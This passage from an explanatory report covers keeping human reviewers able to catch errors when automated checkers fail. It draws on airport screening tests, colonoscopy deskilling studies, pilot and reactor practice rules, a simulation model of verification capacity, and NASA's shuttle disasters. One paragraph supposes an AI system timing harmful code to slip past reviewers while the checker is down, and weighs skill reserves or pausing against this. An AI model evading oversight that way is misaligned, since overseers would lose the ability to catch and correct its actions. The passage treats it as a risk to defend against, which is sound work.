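Over the four years, the average hit rate on planted images rose above 90 per cent. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images every year, but each of its two libraries held only about 1,000, showing some 250 objects from four angles. A screener who saw 345 planted images every six months would have seen many of the objects several times.

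High scores also made the test less informative, because when almost everyone does well, the remaining differences are mostly luck. By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, twice as many as at the start, and no screener saw the 728 needed for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images as the average hit rate nears 90 per cent. An airport that kept them as scores rose would become less able to notice a decline.

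Screeners can also recognise a new image as a fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65 per cent of the images unrealistic when the weapon was projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the remaining two-thirds are enough for the system to serve its purpose. That seems fair, although a screener can raise their score by learning to spot bad editing. Few screeners have seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may also have accepted some fakes that look nothing like a real bomb.

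The score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have a perfect hit rate. The airport knew how many ordinary bags its screeners stopped, but many of those stops were correct because the bag contained a large bottle of water or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray.

Screeners can learn the wrong lesson from the feedback. Those who have only ever found planted images may relax when told that a bag contains none, even though that is the only time the threat could be real. Buser and colleagues give this as a reason to keep running covert tests.

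### Do screeners need a break after 20 minutes?

Under European rules, screeners should not normally review images continuously for more than 20 minutes, and must then stop for at least ten, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research. At a checkpoint they can spend those ten minutes on another job, such as searching bags. This is harder to arrange in the remote rooms where some airports now put their screeners.

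Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, trace the limit to laboratory studies of vigilance like Mackworth's clock experiment, not to research on baggage. Their source is an airport security expert. The limit therefore offers a chance to check whether those studies predict what happens at work.

They generally predict it poorly. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave screeners an hour of simulated baggage, with or without breaks, and found no decrease in performance in either group, though breaks made the hour less distressing. The 2023 study ran for four months at a working airport. One group of 22 screeners could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time, and another group of 19 screened for about 20. Both groups found about 86 per cent of the planted weapons.

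In the longer sessions, however, the hit rate fell over time when bags came quickly, and screeners spent less time on each bag and stopped fewer of them. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern at another airport. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30, but it held steady at lower speeds.

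This evidence has weaknesses that count against abolishing the limit. The screeners in the 2023 study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so few lasted a full hour. They also worked in a quiet room away from the passengers. Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of both studies of hour-long sessions. The researchers suggest a moderate change, to 30 or 40 minutes, if other airports get similar results, which seems reasonable. They also found that differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time, workload, date and hour of day combined, so choosing and training the right people may matter more than session length.

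Mackworth's clock was a poor guide to baggage screening, probably because the two tasks differ. A skipped step on the clock was over in an instant, and a participant whose mind wandered could not go back to it. A bag stays on the screen while the screener searches it, and each one requires a decision. Most people who review AI output also work through items that wait for them, so their managers should probably worry less about attention fading by the twentieth minute than about how many items each person has to clear per hour. Watching a live feed of an AI agent's actions is more like Mackworth's task, and the older results may apply better there.

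### What covert tests can show

In 2015, covert testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got 95 per cent of their dangerous items past airport security, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. Screeners therefore detected 5 per cent, compared with 79 per cent at the European airport.

The two figures do not show that European screeners are 16 times better, because the designers of a covert test decide how hard it is. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. A covert test can also involve the whole checkpoint, including pat-downs and hand searches, so a failure may have little to do with the person at the X-ray machine.

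A single result also cannot show whether performance lasts. Auditors would have to repeat tests of the same difficulty every year or two, with new items and new testers, and compare the rates. Auditors have good reason to keep the details secret, since they would help smugglers, but could still publish the trend.

### Seeded tests for people who review AI

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a proposal to apply this method to AI. The consultant Leigh Coney wants companies to periodically plant errors in AI output, record whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the team. The experience of airports suggests what would make the resulting hit rate meaningful.

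The planted errors must look like real ones and be about as hard to find. A company could take them from past incidents and near misses, then ask a few reviewers to guess which items are fake. If the reviewers can tell, the test measures their skill at spotting fakes. The errors should arrive at random in the ordinary queue, at both busy and quiet times, and the company should retire them before reviewers learn to recognize them. It should also remove each one before anything acts on it, and have the reviewer check the original item again.

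The company also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the hit rate precisely. If a team finds 40 out of 50, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. With 320 out of 400, the range narrows to 76 to 84 per cent. Because people adjust to the rarity of each kind of target, the company would need numbers like these for every type of error it cares about, especially the rare and dangerous ones. It also has to count false alarms, for example by having an expert examine a sample of the harmless items that reviewers flagged.

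Planting errors to test reviewers changes how they behave, even when the test is well made. If 2 per cent of items contain a planted error and one in 10,000 contains a real one, reviewers will behave as though about 2 per cent of items contain errors. That probably makes them more willing to flag items, which is good, but the measured hit rate applies only while the planting continues. A company that tested its reviewers for one month, got a good score and stopped would not know how well they performed over the following year.

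Planted errors also test only for failures that somebody has thought of. In one experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it, though they might have scored very well on planted nodules. An AI review team therefore also needs covert tests from outsiders who choose their own errors and don't tell the team what to look for.

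## Pilots, reactor operators and endoscopists: keeping skills that automation replaces

Tests with planted weapons measure how well airport screeners work with their usual equipment, but reveal much less about how people would manage if equipment they relied on stopped working. Researchers have studied endoscopists and pilots to look for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. American regulators have set minimum amounts of practice for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators.

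### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. A common measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

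Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI during colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors performed without it in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, while the doctors were getting used to it.

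The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). After it arrived, the rate on days without it was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before.

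The doctors' workload also changed during the study. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres filled the free appointments from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thinks the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Without them,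 nobody can check whether the doctors were hurrying.

The results on AI days also suggest that something other than lost skill affected detection. With the software running, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software raises the rate by about eight points on average. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection on both kinds of day. But the difference could be chance, and doctors who had begun to search less carefully might have done worse with the software too. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that exposure to AI may have weakened the performance of doctors in the comparison groups of earlier trials, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

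The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Groups that start unusually high tend to drift back towards the average anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for some of the change.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation of the Polish findings, which they call "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on software to spot polyps may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals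 to schedule practice with the AI off and to track performance with and without it separately. In reply to this and other letters, the Polish team said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

### Did other endoscopists get worse?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but the rise from the first period to the last mostly reflected which of them did the later procedures. Neither group's unaided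 skill changed measurably.

This is reassuring, but for the experienced doctors the confidence interval still allows a moderate loss of about five percentage points. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone.

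A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its doctors worked both with and without AI for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that their detection rates without AI did not decline, and that doctors who started with high rates improved. Ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team thinks the patients probably differed, since the cancers averaged two centimetres across and a doctor should hardly need software to see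 one that size. This explanation is plausible, but the exchange is still a reason to count serious misses separately from trivial ones when testing anyone's unaided skill.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reasonably calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. The case for a lasting loss of skill is weak, and a change of habit fits the studies somewhat better. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Doctors might keep looking in this passive way on days when the AI is unavailable, then stop once it has been removed for good. This would still matter for oversight, because automated checks usually fail while people are still used to having them.

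### Flying by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises what researchers and regulators have learned from them. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In 2014, Casner and colleagues reported that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than they keep the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. This fits a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones when they stop using them. This is a concern for AI oversight because reviewing code or legal drafting involves almost no physical skill.

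Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying experience predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who like flying by hand may both practise more and be better at it, so practice may not explain the whole relationship.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce the skill. In 2016, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flight. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

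### Three landings or seven shifts

Other American rules set a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent work a person must have done to be allowed to do the job. According to Gan and Gan, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to serve.

The rules for reactor operators are more demanding. To keep an active licence, an operator must perform the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every licence holder must also pass an operating test each year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

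A count of landings or shifts is easy to verify, and the FAA would have known more in 2016 if it had collected one for manual flying. But a count measures only exposure, and an operator could spend seven shifts watching a reactor that needed no intervention. The annual test and emergency practice cover the interventions that quiet shifts don't require. The supervised return is also useful because it lets people who are out of practice resume work without relying on their own assessment of their skill.

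The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that employers should require similar practice from knowledge workers who use AI, instead of relying on each person's good intentions. It does not say how much practice would be enough. The aviation and nuclear rules don't show how much other jobs would need either, because they set hours and counts without stating how many errors people should be able to catch by themselves.

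### Why a better checker can leave people worse at checking

Gan and Gan try to make that connection by modelling an organisation, such as one that maintains important software, where an automated checker and human reviewers both look for a particular kind of error. Sometimes the checker is unavailable for a while, and the reviewers have to find the errors without it. Their ability to do this is the organisation's verification capacity. It fades without practice, and in each period the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for.

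The model measures performance with the sensitivity index *d′*, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). If different sources of evidence are independent, their squared *d′* values add up:

*d′*² = baseline + human capability + checker.

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people without special training could achieve, at 0.25. Suppose that training and practice add 2.46, the checker adds 6.25, and the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless items. With the checker working, *d′*² is 8.96, *d′* is about 2.99, and the organisation catches 91 per cent of errors. When the checker fails, *d′*² drops to 2.71 and the reviewers catch 50 per cent.

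Suppose the organisation considers paying for one more unit of human capability. That unit would raise detection by about 11 percentage points when the checker fails, but by only about 2 points when it is working. With a much better checker (one that adds 16), the gain while it is working would be about a tenth of a point. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from skilled people on an ordinary day, so it trains fewer of them.

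In the simulation, the organisation loses 15 per cent of its human capability each period unless it replaces what is lost. The checker works for about 33 periods on average, then fails for about eight. The organisation bears the full cost of every missed error, and its managers know that skill fades. The table shows the results when each of three versions of the checker fails after working well for a long time.

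| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers catch only slightly more errors than people with no special training, who would catch about 13 per cent.

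The managers' choice in the model is still sensible by their own standard. Over the long run, including periods when the checker works and periods when it has failed, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the worst. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. Managers who bear less of the harm let skills decline further. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 per cent.

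A minimum standard would change this at fairly low cost. Suppose a regulator requires every organisation to be able to catch half of all errors whenever its checker fails. This adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one. Even then, the organisation with the best checker spends about a third less than the one with the intermediate checker. The model therefore supports buying the better checker and spending some of the savings on people, rather than using worse tools.

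The pattern of failures matters as well as their total length. Gan and Gan hold the checker's downtime at 20 per cent and compare random failures with failures that tend to last. With random failures, the first unit of human capability is worth 2.46 in the model's units at any time. When failures last, it is worth 4.38 during a failure and 1.98 while the checker works. A company therefore can't work out how much skill it needs just from knowing that its checker is available 80 per cent of the time.

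### The reserve needed while new people train

An organisation could promise to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails. But the training takes time, and errors keep arriving while it lasts.

Gan and Gan give a simple example. The organisation needs a capability of 1, loses 10 per cent of what it has each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. If it starts with exactly 1, it meets the standard in the first period and then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To stay at 1 or above through all four periods, it must start with

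1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

If a share *q* of capability survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the organisation needs 1 ÷ *q*^(*L*−1) times the required amount. With *q* = 0.9, it would need about 2.09 times the required amount if training took eight periods instead of four. The organisation needs a smaller reserve if some trainees are already partway through, or if manual work during the failure keeps people in practice.

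Staff turnover also affects this sum. When trained people leave, less capability survives from one period to the next, and when experienced people join, they add capability. An AI review team that lost a third of its staff every year would have a low *q* even if nobody who stayed forgot anything.

### How far to trust the model

The reserve calculation is little more than arithmetic and holds for any skill that fades at a steady rate. The claim that better checkers lead to weaker reviewers needs more assumptions.

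One assumption is that people and the checker contribute independent evidence. If they rely on the same faulty reference document, they will make the same mistakes, and adding their scores will overstate what they can do together. Adding scores can also understate it, because some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool would make experts more valuable. Gan and Gan acknowledge both possibilities.

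Mathematically, the result holds for any checker if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28 per cent. Many real teams would accept far fewer false alarms than that because they have thousands of harmless items to clear. At such low rates, a small amount of evidence catches almost no errors and further evidence helps more, so a slightly better checker can make human skill more valuable. Even then, the result holds if the checker catches at least half of the errors without skilled reviewers, which is the situation that matters most for strong AI tools.

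The rate of skill loss is the weakest part of the model. At 15 per cent per period, capability halves in a little over four periods, but the length of a period is unspecified and could be a week or a year. The colonoscopy studies cannot be used to estimate the rate because their results differ on whether any lasting loss occurred. If reviewers kept most of their skill for a decade without practice, a team could neglect training for a long time and still have a decent reserve of skill.

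In other ways the model is probably too optimistic. It assumes that everyone notices when the checker fails, but a checker that silently stops recognising a new kind of error could do more damage than an obvious outage. It ignores automation bias, so the 99.3 per cent figure depends on reviewers making perfect use of the checker's output. In the table, new training helps from the next period. The model also lets an organisation with almost no skilled reviewers left restart training at the usual price, although it might struggle to find teachers.

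Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They are more confident than Gan and Gan that the loss is already happening. Some of their evidence is only distantly related to overseeing agents, such as a study of brain activity in people who used AI to write essays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

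Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could test the mechanism. A company would give a new checking tool to its teams one at a time, in random order, until all had it. Researchers would measure each team's unaided detection beforehand, record how much practice and training people got afterwards, and regularly test them with the tool switched off. Because teams would get the tool at different times, the researchers could separate its effect from anything that changed for all teams at once, such as the workload in Poland. They could also give extra training to randomly chosen teams to see whether it prevents a decline.

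If unaided detection stayed level while practice fell, that would be evidence against the model. If a small amount of training were enough to maintain the skill, the mechanism might be real, but the problem would be easy to solve.

### What else could cover a failure

Keeping skilled people in reserve is only one way to cope with a broken checker. A second automated checker might also work, if it does not fail at the same time. Two models from the same company, or two that rely on the same incorrect reference material, may well miss the same errors. A company would have to test the second checker on the cases that the first one misses.

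During the failure, reviewers can also flag items on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increases detection from 50.0 to 78.9 per cent in the intermediate organisation, and from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent in the one with the best checker. This requires no new training, but someone would have to deal with 200 false alarms per 1,000 harmless items instead of 50. A team could probably manage that for a few days, but over months it would risk the alert fatigue seen in hospitals.

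Stopping the service is the most complete protection when the decision can wait, and it requires no skill at detecting errors. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is running again, but a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-flight when the autopilot disconnects. Many uses of AI are more like the colonoscopy, although a business that has cut its staff may be unable to function while the AI is off.

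Stopping becomes more attractive when the errors may be deliberate. An AI system that was trying to get harmful code past its reviewers could wait for the checker to fail, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 per cent of errors. Gan and Gan do not model this strategy, but they note that a reserve which is sufficient at every moment would deny the system that opportunity, at least for the kind of error the reserve covers. The reserve would have to be large, because people would need a capability of 15.5 to catch 99 per cent of errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, more than six times what the intermediate organisation has. A company that needs that standard should probably plan to pause the system instead.

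### Testing an AI review team without its checker

An AI review team can use the same mathematics to measure its verification capacity. It first chooses a specific kind of error, such as a security flaw in code written by an AI agent, and decides how many of these errors its reviewers must catch without the usual checker. It also has to determine what information the reviewers would still have during a failure. If the checker and the activity logs run on the same servers, for example, the reviewers should take the test without either.

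The team then needs new cases with known answers. Real errors are often too rare, so the team will have to plant most of them, taking the precautions that airports have learned to take. The cases should resemble the work reviewers would face if the checker failed. If the checker is most likely to fail on unfamiliar code, a test on familiar code will make the reviewers look better prepared than they are.

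Suppose that a team tests itself on 400 items with errors and 400 without, and gets these (invented) results:

| Who checks | Errors caught | Harmless items flagged | *d′* | *d′*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues without special training | 13% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reviewers alone | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| Checker alone | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 7.19 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 86% | 5% | 2.73 | 7.43 |

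The reviewers' own capability is 3.60 − 0.27, or about 3.3. To catch 90 per cent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a *d′* of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93, which means a capability of about 8.3, and they have 40 per cent of that. If they accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless items during a failure, they would catch about 85 per cent of the errors, which is close to 90 per cent.

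The last row of the table should worry the team's manager more than the second. If the reviewers and the checker contributed independent evidence and the reviewers used all of it, their combined *d′*² would be about 10.8 and they would catch 95 per cent of errors. They catch 86 per cent, hardly more than the checker does alone. The reviewers may be deferring to the checker, or catching only the errors that it also catches. A checker that gives a pass or fail instead of a score would explain part of the shortfall. The manager could check the errors that reviewers caught when working alone but missed when the checker had passed the item.

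Repeating the test shows how fast the skill fades, but a small test cannot reliably detect the loss over a single period. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 harmless items measures *d′*² with a standard error of about 0.8, while their intermediate organisation would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice. A team would need larger tests, longer gaps between them or results pooled across many reviewers. It should also record how much unaided checking each person does, a figure the FAA lacked.

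When a developer replaces an AI model, the new model's errors may be harder to find, so reviewers' test scores could fall even if their skills haven't faded. Pilots and reactor operators mostly avoid this problem. To tell the two causes apart, an AI team could set aside cases from older models and include a few that reviewers haven't seen in each test. If reviewers did as well as before on the old models' errors but worse on the new model's, they would need training on the new model more than general practice.

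Training records show the last number, how long a newcomer takes to become competent. If this team lost 10 per cent of its capability each quarter and needed four quarters to train someone, it would need 8.3 × 1.372, or about 11.4, at the start of a failure, more than three times what it has. Few managers would pay for that much, but they could still adopt a version of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of checking done without the tool, a regular unaided test, and a period of supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set that minimum by finding out how much practice keeps people's scores from falling, and raise it if the scores fell anyway.

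## The space shuttle: how reforms after one disaster wore away before the next

A minimum standard like the one for reactor operators protects people only while the organisation keeps to it. NASA adopted a set of safety reforms after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It had weakened or reversed several of those reforms by 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth with seven people aboard.

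Two official investigations left an unusually detailed record. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, studied the first disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the second and much of what happened between them.

### Seals that were not supposed to burn

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

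On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Senior managers were not told at the review before the next flight. In 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, accepted test results showing that the backup ring might not seal once the joint bent under pressure. That made the joint a "Criticality 1" item, meaning its failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup or a waiver, and officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would nearly always work.

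Gas damaged two more primary rings on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent. The commission found damage in the joints between segments on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. A likely cause was that staff had begun using higher-pressure air in a safety check of the seals, which could blow holes in the protective putty and give hot gas a path to the rings.

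In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint, though Thiokol had predicted at most 0.070 inches. The ring never sealed, and only the damaged backup held. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until engineers had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and his superiors elsewhere in NASA did not know it existed.

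That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recommended closing this one while his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger flew five days later with no record of a waiver.

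The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Managers looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. Across all earlier flights, rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 at 63°F or colder, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest earlier flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

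### How damage becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises the idea, people gradually redefine anomalies as normal. Engineers find unexpected damage, study it and set a limit that seems safe. They then expect damage within that limit and investigate only what falls outside past experience.

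NASA's managers had evidence of a fault on flight after flight, and they took each safe return as a sign that the fault was tolerable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". The baggage screeners' shift in criterion is different because it reflects a correct belief that bombs are rare.

Vaughan concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct", which she said contradicted the commission. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous and failed to tell senior officials. Vaughan thinks NASA's layers of administration kept information from people without anyone needing to hide it, which she calls "structural secrecy". For example, after an unusually cold launch in January 1985, Marshall's managers discussed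 an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature, but by the time it reached headquarters it had been reduced to a single chart that left temperature out.

Her explanation fits the years up to 1984 very well, but it fits the last year less well. The damage in April 1985 was more than twice the predicted maximum, and Marshall itself considered it serious enough for a launch constraint. Managers had clear evidence that their limit was wrong, and they still justified further flights.

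### Foam that was not supposed to fall

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle, but debris damaged the shuttle on its first flight, in April 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-protection tiles. Foam loss soon became routine, and photographs show it on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

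Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The ramp lost foam in June 1983, January 1990 and June 1992. It also lost foam in October 1992 and in 1994, but nobody noticed until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board made NASA go back through its pictures. After the June 1992 loss, one NASA office closed its file by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers came to use the two descriptions almost interchangeably, even though they contradict each other about whether foam loss was dangerous.

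The sixth loss came in October 2002, when a piece of foam of about 240 cubic inches hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier bipod loss that it knew of as an in-flight anomaly, which staff had to resolve or explain before the next launch. This time managers declined to class it that way. They asked the tank team to find the cause, but the deadline slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

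At a review on 31 October 2002, the tank's manager argued for continuing to fly because foam had not caused serious damage in 112 flights and the people who applied it each had over 20 years' experience. NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding another such loss of foam at 99 per cent. The board later found that the left ramp had shed foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 per cent.

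The record of safe landings was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Before Columbia's last flight, the ramp had shed foam six times without destroying a shuttle. If each loss had carried a 39 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding disaster all six times. Including a hundred flights on which the ramp stayed intact doesn't help estimate the danger when it sheds foam.

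### Asking for pictures

A piece of foam from the left ramp hit Columbia's wing during its launch on 16 January 2003, and staff discovered the strike the next day. A similar strike had occurred in December 1988, when debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis. On that flight, Mission Control immediately had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and a missing tile, and may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate happened to be under the gap.

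Columbia had no robot arm, but there were other ways to inspect the shuttle. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* recounts eight missed opportunities during the flight. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, sent an e-mail asking about a crew inspection and got no answer. Managers also turned down an offer of satellite images.

The engineers wanted pictures because they could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Managers already believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and they expected the engineers to prove that the pictures were needed, which was hard to do without knowing the extent of the damage. The Rogers Commission had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986, after NASA had required Thiokol to prove that a launch was unsafe. Some managers also assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit, but the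 board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

### What became of the reforms

NASA took 32 months to return to flight after Challenger. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, it announced a plan to cut the shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year, partly because of a feeling that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built up too many layers of inspection.

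| Reform proposed in 1986 | What had happened by early 2003 |
|---|---|
| Redesign the booster joint | NASA did this before flying again |
| Strengthen central control of the shuttle programme | NASA moved control to headquarters, back to Johnson Space Center in 1996, and to headquarters again in 2002 |
| Give a headquarters safety office direct authority across the agency | NASA created the office but not the authority; each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to its director |
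| Fly only as often as resources allow | NASA reduced the number of flights, but tied them to a fixed date for a space station launch |

The changes to who held power mostly did not last, though the technical repair did. The safety office never received the authority the commission had recommended, so that reform was incomplete from the start.

Over the decade before Columbia's loss, the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, shrank from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The number of NASA employees on the programme fell faster, by 55 per cent, and the number at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

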